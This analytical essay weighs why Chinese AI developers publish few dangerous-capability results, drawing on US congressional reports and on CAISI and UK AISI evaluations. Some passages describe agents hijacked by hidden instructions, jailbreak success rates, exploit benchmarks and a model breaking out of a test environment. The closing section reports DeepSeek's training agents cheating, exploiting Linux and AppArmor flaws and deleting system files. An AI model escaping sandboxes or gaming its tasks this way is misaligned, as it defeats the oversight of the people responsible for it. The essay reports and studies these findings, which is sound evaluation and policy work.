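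If other officials reason the same way, a developer that reported alarming capabilities in its own model would be more likely to have the model banned from American offices than to lose access to chips. A ban might still matter to Alibaba, because many people abroad download Qwen. But an explanation of the developers' silence would then have to give the risk of losing customers as much weight as the risk of losing chips.

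### How DeepSeek, Nvidia and Beijing replied

Nvidia responded to *DeepSeek Unmasked* on the day it came out, saying that the company followed the government's export rules "to the letter" and that products it sold through Singapore went on to places such as the United States and Taiwan, not China (Claims Journal, 2025). DeepSeek and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond.

The report did not come up at the Chinese foreign ministry's briefing the next day either, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on April 17, 2025* (2025). Reporters asked about President Xi's trip to Malaysia, US tariffs and British worries that Chinese-made drones were photographing important sites. On the drones, Lin Jian replied that China never asks companies to collect data illegally, an answer that would also have applied to DeepSeek.

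The ministry had defended the company a month earlier, after reports that parts of the Commerce Department had banned DeepSeek from government devices. Spokeswoman Mao Ning said that China opposed "overstretching" the idea of national security and would protect its firms' rights (Zhou, 2025, *China opposes politicizing trade and tech issues*).

A company may miss a reporter's deadline for many reasons, so DeepSeek's silence that day is weak evidence, but it gives some context for the company's silence about dangerous capabilities. The committee had accused DeepSeek of spying for the Chinese state, which a firm with foreign users would presumably want to deny. If DeepSeek avoids arguing publicly with Washington even then, its failure to publish biosecurity tests may not need a separate explanation.

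Avoiding public argument with Washington could itself be a response to American pressure, but that motive is much vaguer than the one in the hypothesis, and it doesn't require DeepSeek to have run any tests.

### The accusations of copying

Distillation had been one charge among four in *DeepSeek Unmasked*. By 2026 it was a leading complaint of US developers about their Chinese competitors.

In February, OpenAI said that most of the unauthorised distillation it saw on its platform seemed to come from China, and that DeepSeek used third-party routers to hide where its requests came from. The same month, Anthropic accused three Chinese start-ups, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting capabilities from its Claude models on an industrial scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

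Both accusers compete with the firms they accused, and their evidence comes from their own account records, which outsiders can't inspect. Google reported a sharp rise in attempts to copy its Gemini models, but did not attribute them only to China.

In its complaint, Anthropic argued that a model made by copying would probably lack the original's safeguards, including those against help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and that the copying strengthened the case for chip controls. Chinese developers supposedly fear supplying this argument by disclosing dangerous capabilities, but Anthropic based it on how the models were built and didn't need a Chinese firm's test results.

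The select committee took up these accusations in its spring 2026 report on what China buys and copies. Its eight findings cover purchases of chipmaking equipment, legal purchases of AI chips, use of chips abroad through cloud services, servicing of restricted machines, shell companies, smuggling, distillation and weak penalties. As in 2025, the committee reported no biological, cyber or autonomy tests.

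The committee wanted BIS to consider adding the three companies Anthropic had accused, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, to the Entity List, with a presumption that it would refuse licences. The committee also repeated press reports that Alibaba was training its newest Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centres, and that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, was deploying about 36,000 advanced Nvidia chips in Malaysia. It did not propose listing either company. Existing rules did not stop Chinese firms from using chips this way, so the committee asked Congress to change the law.

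The committee seems to have listed firms over accusations of fraud, without considering how dangerous their models were. The talk of sanctions against Moonshot in July, after US officials accused it of copying Fable 5, fits this pattern.

The committee opened its 2025 report with an unnamed US executive's estimate that the American lead was only about three months. In its 2026 report, it argued that China could not field a competitive AI industry without Western equipment, chips and cloud services, as well as capabilities taken from US models. Both can be true, since a close rival may still depend on Western suppliers. But together they leave a Chinese developer with little to gain from adjusting what it publishes, because advocates can say the controls are urgent if its models look strong and working if they look weak.

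The committed advocates are close to Milgrom's case of a decision-maker who has resolved to ignore what he hears. Officials who haven't made up their minds are harder to predict, and a developer's self-report might matter more to them.

### An argument from what the models can do

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes an argument closer to the one that a Chinese developer's own report of dangerous capabilities would support. *Red Lines*, which it published in June 2026, reviews the models of seven Chinese developers and argues that the US government should judge those models by what they can do, whether or not American models can do more. It concludes that Chinese systems can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations. On biology, it cites virology test scores, but its summary claims only that the models "raise concerns".

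CNAS could make this case without the developers' help because anyone can test a model with open weights. It cites, for example, CAISI's finding that agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those built on US models. Advocates in Washington have used worrying results published by outsiders, so they would probably also use results published by a developer.

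An admission from a Chinese developer would probably be most useful to US lawmakers and officials if it concerned biology, where CNAS had the least evidence. If Alibaba reported that Qwen gave a novice real help with a virus, officials could cite a finding instead of "concerns", and nobody could dismiss it as American propaganda.

But none of the six recommendations in *Red Lines* calls for new chip controls or blacklisting. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release, and the Energy Department to run a classified testing programme. It complains that Commerce had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all of them late. CNAS therefore responded to the shortage of information by asking for more government testing, which a developer with bad results to hide would probably not want.

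CNAS complains that no Chinese AI developer has faced sanctions since 2024, but this overlooks Zhipu's addition to the Entity List in January 2025. It attributes the most significant risks to China's political system rather than to the models themselves, so a reassuring safety report from a Chinese company would be unlikely to change its view.

### The blacklisting decisions

Commerce put Zhipu, now Z.ai, on the Entity List in January 2025, saying the company advanced China's military modernisation through AI research. Zhipu said this had no factual basis. In March Commerce added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which it accused of developing large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes.

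Commerce mentioned no dangerous-capability test in either case. But its published explanations are very short, sometimes a single sentence for a whole group of organisations, so officials may have relied on other facts that they never made public.

The legal standard for adding an organisation to the Entity List is broad enough to cover a developer's own report of a dangerous capability. Commerce can list an organisation if specific facts give it reasonable cause to believe that the organisation is involved, or is likely to become involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. If a company reported that its model could help make a weapon and then released the weights, officials could cite that as grounds for listing it. When they listed Zhipu and the Beijing academy, they cited military ties instead.

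A committee of officials from several departments approved DeepSeek for the list in 2025, according to *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026), a June Reuters report in The Straits Times. Commerce then withheld the listing because the administration wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. More than 100 other companies were in the same position.

Commerce never published the listing, so it never stated its grounds. According to Reuters, a senior State Department official alleged that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence services and had tried to get advanced chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia, and Anthropic and OpenAI alleged that it had copied US models.

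DeepSeek's silence about dangerous capabilities evidently didn't stop officials from approving its listing, but US trade diplomacy kept the listing from being published, at least until June 2026. If political caution is all that keeps DeepSeek off the list, a frank report of frightening capabilities could still matter, because it would give the officials who want to publish the listing a new argument against further delay.

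One of Reuters' sources said the companies awaiting Commerce's action alongside DeepSeek included several that officials had selected because they had supplied Russian drones recovered in Poland. If that didn't persuade Commerce to risk a quarrel with Beijing, a virology score from an AI company might not have either.

### When the model was American

The US government has used export controls in response to a model's capabilities, but the developer was a US company. In June 2026, a Commerce Department letter required licences for any foreign person to use Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Foreign access to Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, which suggests that officials had worried about what people abroad could do with it.

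This order is evidence that the US government treats dangerous capabilities as an export-control matter. It supports the third claim more strongly than anything in the committee's reports.

Extending this to a Chinese developer would be difficult, however. Commerce can't recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded. It could blacklist the developer or cut off its chips, which might slow the next model, but officials would have to decide that this was worthwhile even though the first model would still be in circulation.

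The order also doesn't show that publishing test results gets a developer into trouble. The letter is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether officials were reacting to Anthropic's own results, government tests or something else. A Chinese executive could take the order as a warning against candour. But Anthropic got permission to offer Fable abroad again within weeks, after adding safeguards, so the executive could equally wonder whether a company with no safeguards to show would do as well.

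### What the developers believed

These documents show the reasons US lawmakers and officials gave, but the hypothesis is about what executives in Hangzhou and Beijing feared, and those executives may not have read the documents closely. An executive who had never opened *DeepSeek Unmasked* could still keep quiet because he believed that one bad biology result would get his company blacklisted. Even if his fear was exaggerated, he would be acting on fear of US controls. Another executive might know the American cases in detail and stay silent only because his regulators at home would dislike the publicity.

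The absence of self-reports from this evidence does not show that a self-report would have been harmless. The committee would write much the same report, based on a privacy policy, a statement by OpenAI and an estimate of how many chips DeepSeek owns, under either of two explanations. Chinese developers may stay silent because they know US officials would seize on any admission, or officials would barely notice one and the developers have published nothing because they never ran the tests. To tell which is true, someone would have to publish a worrying result and see how US officials responded.

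## US government tests of Chinese models and the replies to them

CAISI publishes test results for Chinese models whether or not their developers want it to. Its evaluations partly substitute for a developer's own admission, because they give US officials facts about a model and outsiders can see how the officials respond. Between September 2025 and July 2026, CAISI published five evaluations, covering models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai.

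The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 on President Biden's instructions, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025 (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time that people had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that observers expected the institute to turn from safety to speeding up AI, but it kept testing models.

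Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to study leading Chinese models and publish the results. CAISI must also assess how widely people use foreign AI, the state of international competition, and whether foreign models carry security flaws or political influence, according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI is therefore responsible for both looking for dangers in Chinese models and tracking the competition between countries.

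### The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published its evaluation of three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and the newer V3.1). CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and the open-weight gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, including private tests it had built with universities and other federal agencies.

The best US model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where NIST says the best US model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI later published the underlying scores in a table. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5 solved 73.5% and V3.1 solved 40%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, Opus 4 solved 66.7% and V3.1 solved 54.8%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the two countries' best models were about a point apart.

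CAISI also tested how easily attackers could hijack AI agents built on the models. An attacker does this by hiding instructions in material that the agent reads while doing an ordinary job for a user, such as sorting email. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading US models to follow the hidden instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, also reports that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the US models.

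A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

Neither figure measures a dangerous capability. A hijacked agent usually harms the person using it, and the jailbreak result shows only how readily R1-0528 answers a criminal's questions.

CAISI seems to have tested only general scientific knowledge in biology. The benchmarks it has named from this evaluation include GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. A model could do well on those and still be unable to help someone fix failing virus cultures. If DeepSeek had a worrying virology result it hadn't published, this evaluation did not reveal it. The models also worked as agents on hacking and programming tasks, which takes some autonomy,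 but none of the named benchmarks tested whether a model could copy itself to another machine or escape its operator's control.

### DeepSeek's figures and CAISI's

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. Five weeks later, CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. The two models had the same score on Cybench. The rest of the evaluation found heavy political censorship in Chinese, light censorship in English, and few downloads. CAISI reported nothing about pathogens or self-replication.

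The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, is more useful here because CAISI (2026) compared its own results with the developer's. According to DeepSeek's data, V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out roughly two months earlier, but in CAISI's tests it was about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

DeepSeek doesn't seem to have made its scores up. CAISI reran GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, and got the same result as DeepSeek. The difference came mostly from the choice of tests. V4 Pro was level with the leading US models in mathematics and science but fell behind on three tests that DeepSeek had left out:

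| Test | What it measures | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking puzzles | 32% | 46% | 71% |

CAISI estimated the 32% from a sample of the puzzles. It fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw any results, so it could not have chosen them because DeepSeek did badly on them.

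DeepSeek chose tests that made V4 Pro look six months closer to the US frontier than CAISI thought it was, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company is afraid to alarm Washington. A developer that decided what to publish based on US export controls would have had every reason to look further behind. DeepSeek may still have been cautious about biology, where a high score doesn't attract customers, but on general ability it evidently cared more about its reputation than about Washington's reaction.

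### How CAISI turns scores into months

CAISI's method comes from exam marking, where it goes by the name of item response theory. Models take the place of students and test problems take the place of exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each problem has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the problem is

**p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))**

In CAISI's scoring, a model has a one-half chance of solving a problem when its ability equals the problem's difficulty. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models, weighting cyber, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics equally. It then rescales the abilities so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a problem by ten.

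V4 Pro scored 800 points, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A 200-point lead roughly triples the odds of solving a problem. If V4 Pro solves a problem half the time, Opus 4.6 would solve it about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

CAISI measures a Chinese model's lag in months by finding when US models reached the same level. The closest match was GPT-5, so CAISI put V4 Pro's lag at eight months.

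The estimated lag depends heavily on which tests are included. A model that is nearly level in mathematics and far behind in hacking has no single true lag, and CAISI chose to use equal weights. The mathematics tests also barely distinguish the best models, because several of them score above 95%.

#### Is the gap widening?

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected to CAISI's chart of US and Chinese progress, which shows a widening gap. It pointed to an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, in which the gap stays roughly constant, and suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda.

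Part of this may be due to the units used to measure the gap. Suppose US models gain 40 points a month and China trails by eight months, or 320 points. If both countries speed up to 60 points a month and China still trails by eight months, the gap widens to 480 points but is unchanged in months. In its text, CAISI says only that the US lead tends to be about eight months.

British tests suggest the opposite on cyber. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's model-testing body, found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. It used 70 short tasks at four difficulty levels and simulated networks. It warned that the comparison did not predict whether open models would match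 the most recent jumps by Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

By the autumn, estimates of the gap between US and Chinese models varied. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) cited experts who thought China was erasing the US lead, but noted that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had dropped from third to ninth in the Artificial Analysis ranking within about two months. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Tom's Hardware later reported a September estimate that Chinese models were three to six months behind. It suggested the gap might grow to nine months as the US closed off access to rented chips and American developers made their models harder to copy.

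An official who wants tighter controls can find a number to support them in either direction, and so can one who doesn't.

### GLM-5.2 and the biology questions

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). CAISI judged the model's general ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

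CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) lists what the developer had published on each subject. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 fell between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI recorded that Z.ai had reported no benchmark results for cyber ability, resistance to hijacking, or safeguards.

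Some of the information Z.ai left out of its announcement was favorable. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, and CAISI judged the model probably more resistant than other open-weight models. If Z.ai had run such a test, it would have had a good result to advertise and no obvious reason to fear the US government's reaction. More likely, it hadn't run one or didn't think the result was important enough to include.

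CAISI then gave the model 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, and it refused most of them, even with a jailbreak. It never refused when CAISI used it as an agent to build attacks on known software flaws without saying that the purpose was criminal. A developer that published only the first result would report a high refusal rate without disclosing that its model writes exploits on request.

The biology test was the first in the series aimed directly at misuse. CAISI wrote a private set of sensitive biological questions and measured how often the models answered and how much relevant detail they gave. GLM-5.2 answered much more often and in more detail than the US models, but less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

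But CAISI did not check whether the answers were right. A model would score as fully compliant whether its protocol for growing a virus worked or was a plausible invention. The result shows that GLM-5.2's safeguards are weaker than those of US models, but not whether the model could help anyone make a weapon, which a developer would disclose in a frank self-report.

CAISI also tested the models with their trained refusals intact. Users can remove these refusals from open-weight models, so CAISI described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

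### Kimi K3 and ExploitBench

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together and published their findings on 23 July.

Their main test was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code on web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed it. Because the patch shows roughly where the flaw is, the test measures how well the model can exploit a known flaw, not whether it can find a new one.

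The model then tries to build the most powerful attack it can. It might begin by making V8 crash, then read and write parts of memory that should be off limits, and then take control of the order in which the program runs its instructions. The most advanced step is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. ExploitBench has 16 of these markers of progress. The score is the share of available markers that a model reaches across all 41 flaws, so a model can score 30% without completing an attack.

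Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the best US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It reached arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the best US models did so on an average of 20. CAISI had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% two weeks earlier, so small differences on this test don't mean much.

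The second test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 computers and an attack path of 32 steps. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best US models to step 28.5. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. Reaching step 17 is therefore less than half the work.

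Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the model can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it access. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network would be harder to attack.

The comparison probably understates how much Kimi K3 matters to an ordinary criminal. The testers switched off the US models' outer safeguards to see how much the models could do, but a member of the public would face those safeguards. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

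This was the first evaluation in the series to plainly describe a dangerous capability in a Chinese model. It covered only cyber capabilities, not biology. On autonomy, Ding and Anderson later reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Kimi K3 had broken out of a UK AISI testing environment but had not gone on to attack other companies' websites. US officials learned all of this without needing Moonshot to disclose it.

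### The replies

The coverage discussed here includes no public reply from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai to any of these evaluations. This is weak evidence that they stayed silent, since people outside China could easily have missed a post on Chinese social media.

When Chinese officials responded to American pressure on AI companies, they were answering other charges. The commerce ministry told the US to stop "smearing and sanction threats" and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Criticizes US 'Smearing, Sanction Threats' Against Chinese AI Firms*. In September 2026, after US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai of distilling American models, the ministry called the claims groundless and accused the US of seeking a monopoly, according to KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*.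 Neither report mentions ExploitBench, jailbreaks or CAISI.

Some Chinese readers encountered this kind of evidence through CNAS's *Red Lines*, which drew on CAISI's findings. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) carried a Chinese version of that report, with an introduction by its Chinese publishers. The publishers wrote that the report did not represent objective fact, and that Americans ultimately used such security threats to lobby their government to suppress China. An executive who shared that view would expect little good from giving Washington another threat to cite, but might also conclude that Washington would find one anyway.

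The sharpest criticism of the 2025 evaluation came from outside China, from Eric Hartford, who makes AI models with their refusals removed. He called it a political hit piece. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he complains that CAISI used secret benchmarks nobody could check, left out other open models such as Meta's Llama, and treated an ordinary shortage of safety training as a national security matter. He also stresses that CAISI found no spyware or backdoors in the weights.

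He is partly right. Outsiders can't rerun a private test, and with gpt-oss as the only open-weight US model in the comparison, it is hard to tell how much DeepSeek's weak safeguards reflect a problem with Chinese models and how much a problem with open-weight models. But private tests are useful because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen, and V4 Pro's results later showed how differently a model can perform on private and public tests. CAISI's evaluations have also become easier to check. Its GLM-5.2 assessment describes each benchmark, and two of the main cyber tests are public.

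Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, saw the Kimi K3 result as a challenge to Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese open models. Moonshot could have made the same argument, but there's no sign that it tried.

### A low score gave no protection

Lutnick's statement on the 2025 evaluation suggests that weak results could still count against a Chinese developer with US officials. He announced that American AI "dominates", with DeepSeek far behind, and then said that this weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

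CAISI made two qualifications that Lutnick left out. It wrote that including a model in the report was not a claim that the model was superior "on any specific task or in general", and that CAISI's measurements had known limitations, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates*.

Representative Darin LaHood hoped the evaluation would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies compared Chinese models to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company whose equipment the US has spent years removing from its networks.

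In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released a joint report that describes both strengths and weaknesses in Chinese models. The report attributes the models' spread partly to their near-frontier performance, but also says that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. It warns that the risks grow as the models improve, and that the models may behave in ways "ordinary evaluations may not detect". A committee with these views would have trouble accepting any reassuring result, whoever published it.

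The Decoder suggested that Kimi K3 scored poorly on hacking because Moonshot had trained it on the outputs of Anthropic's models, which block advanced hacking requests. On this reading, the low score supports the accusation of copying that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had recently made. The evidence is circumstantial, since Moonshot may instead have put less effort into cyber skills.

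Qian writes that evaluations over the past year kept placing Chinese models behind American ones, while Americans kept saying that China was catching up. She thinks perceived threats shape the debate more than benchmarks do.

These examples weaken the hypothesis somewhat. If officials will use any result against a developer, publishing a bad one adds less to its risk, though the examples don't show that it adds nothing. LaHood wanted DeepSeek banned from government devices, which would have lost the company some customers but no chips. The findings he and Kaushik relied on were also mostly about poor security, so a model that was weak but hard to subvert might have attracted less attention. And no government test has yet shown a Chinese model giving real help with a pathogen, so nobody knows whether officials would treat that result like the earlier ones or respond by adding the developer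 to the Entity List.

### What CAISI can publish for them

Testing has become quick. The dates below are for the oldest model in the 2025 evaluation and for each later one:

| Model | Released | Government results published | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | About eight months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 days |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | A month at most |
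| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 days |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 days |

A Chinese developer that released open weights in the summer of 2026 had to expect the US government to publish the model's cyber test results within weeks. Withholding its own results would delay the news by about a month. Fear of US controls is therefore a poor reason for silence about cyber capabilities, unless the developer hadn't noticed how fast the US tests had become.

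In June 2026 Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out a new executive order on AI, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order called for a classified process for testing cyber ability. Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the White House on 26 June asking it to let CAISI keep publishing. He argued, among other reasons, that its reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses against using unsafe Chinese models. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment three weeks later, so the pause was either short or didn't cover Chinese models.

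A pause of this kind does not reassure the developer, because CAISI was to keep testing and sharing its results within the government. The officials who decide on export controls would still see the results, without the developer knowing what they had seen.

Models are harder for outsiders to test when their developers keep the weights private. According to Ding and Anderson, Alibaba released the latest version of its main Qwen model without the weights, so CAISI can't run the model on its own machines. CAISI can still test a model through the developer's service, as the Kimi K3 evaluation suggests, though the hosting arrangements in that case limited what the two institutes could run.

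In biology, a Chinese developer's silence could still conceal something that US government tests haven't revealed. After five evaluations, CAISI had published only general science scores and a count of how often models answer sensitive questions on biology. The CNAS report goes a little further, citing a virology test on which DeepSeek R1 scored 38.6%, against a human average of 22.6%, according to Huxiu. But a test score doesn't show whether the model would enable a novice to do something in a laboratory that he couldn't do without it. Finding that out takes people, a laboratory and months of work, and a developer that had run such a study would know something about its model that CAISI didn't.

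#### Would an admission count for more?

A defender of the hypothesis could reply that people can dismiss a rival government's test, as Hartford did, but would believe a company that spoke against its own interest.

This is a good argument about audiences abroad. A ministry in Brazil or Indonesia choosing between models might well dismiss a report from the US Commerce Department but take the same finding seriously from Moonshot. The argument is much weaker for the officials who run US export controls. They already trust CAISI, which is also part of the Commerce Department, and have little reason to trust a Chinese company. When CAISI and DeepSeek disagreed about V4 Pro, the department was very unlikely to accept DeepSeek's figures.

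Admitting that a model is dangerous can also serve the developer's interests. A developer that says its model is alarmingly good at hacking is also advertising it, and American officials who have watched developers promote their own products may treat the claim as advertising. They would have more reason to believe a similar admission about pathogens, because it wouldn't help sell the model.

A developer's own report would prove that the company knew its model was dangerous, which an outside test cannot do. CAISI can show that a model helps with an attack, but the developer can say it did not know. If Moonshot reported that Kimi K3 gave dangerous help with a virus and then released the weights, an official drafting an Entity List case could cite the report as evidence that the company knew of the danger and released the model anyway. That seems a real reason for a lawyer in Beijing to advise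 against publishing the result, and perhaps against running the test, though concern about Chinese regulators might lead to the same advice.

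## What Chinese developers publish and what they withhold

In September 2025 the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that DeepSeek had quietly evaluated the risks of its most advanced models and had not published the results. This report is the closest thing to direct evidence that a Chinese developer has tested for dangerous capabilities and withheld the results, but it is weak evidence.

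The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and DeepSeek did not comment. Chang and Hsiao say no details of the evaluation's scope or timing were available. They describe it as an assessment of risks to public safety and social stability, which could mean a bioweapons test or a check on politically sensitive answers. Their article also mentions a warning, based on Shanghai AI Lab's tests rather than DeepSeek's, that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models might copy themselves onto other machines.

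An anonymous report like this should still raise a reader's estimate of the chance that DeepSeek ran such tests. Suppose the reader first put that chance at 30%, and that a report of this kind is four times as likely to appear if DeepSeek had run them as if it hadn't. The odds then rise from 3:7 to 12:7, or about 63%. The factor of four is a guess and may be too high, because someone at the company may have wanted it to look responsible, and several sources may have heard the story from one person.

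Even if the report is accurate, it establishes only that DeepSeek ran some tests. Nobody has described the results. Fear of Washington would give DeepSeek little reason to hide reassuring results.

DeepSeek may also have reported the results to the Chinese government. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, which translates Chinese writing on AI, cites an interview with Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor. According to the interview, Chinese rules on frontier AI don't require regular attempts to make models misbehave. They depend mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government". A firm could therefore test its model and report the results only to its regulator. Observers abroad couldn't distinguish this from an attempt to hide the results from Washington.

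### DeepSeek's reports before and after US scrutiny

If US scrutiny made DeepSeek more secretive, its technical reports should have become less informative about dangerous capabilities after April 2025, when the House select committee published its case against the company.

DeepSeek's R1 preprint of January 2025 reported scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, but no tests of biological misuse, hacking or autonomy. The peer-reviewed version, published in Nature in September 2025, added a safety assessment. DeepSeek measured how often R1 gave unsafe answers, including under jailbreaks, and rated the model's inherent safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o. It also acknowledged that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning made such plans more workable.

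DeepSeek therefore published more about safety after the committee's report than before it. But the added tests measured which requests R1 would agree to answer, not how capable it was of developing a virus or breaking into a computer system. If the South China Morning Post was right, DeepSeek published its refusal results and withheld its frontier-risk results at around the same time. A developer that feared how people would react to its frontier-risk results might disclose selectively in this way, though the pattern doesn't show whose reaction it feared.

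DeepSeek's report on its next major model, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has chapters on architecture, infrastructure and training, but none on safety. Its opening summary of results covers knowledge, reasoning, agent tasks and long documents. DeepSeek did volunteer that V4-Pro's reasoning was about three to six months behind the leading models, a smaller gap than the eight months CAISI estimated for the model overall.

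In September 2026, DeepSeek released a smaller successor and published its cyber scores in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the source of the scores below. DeepSeek gave no SEC-Bench Pro score for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's model from the previous month.

| Cyber test | DeepSeek V4-Flash | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | GLM-5.3 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 76.7% | 88.1% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 30.9% | 62.8% | – | 74.3% |
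| ExploitGym | 1.8% | 15.3% | 15.0% | 33.7% |

DeepSeek announced that V4.1-Flash was the best open-source model on cyber tasks. It added one sentence saying that these skills are dual-use and encouraging people to use them responsibly, for example to find and fix flaws.

A month earlier, Z.ai had warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would withhold the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In DeepSeek's own table, V4.1-Flash scores slightly higher than GLM-5.3 on both tests that list scores for the two models. DeepSeek was thus advertising a level of skill that Z.ai had publicly warned about, which a developer worried about looking dangerous to American officials would be unlikely to do.

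#### Agents that broke the rules

DeepSeek also openly reported behaviour related to autonomy risk. It wrote that agents in training often tried to cheat or accidentally crashed their environment. Some exploited recently disclosed flaws in Linux, including one in AppArmor, a tool that restricts what programs can do. Others extracted answers from servers that supply software packages, or deleted critical system files or the whole file system. DeepSeek responded by tightening each agent's permissions and network access.

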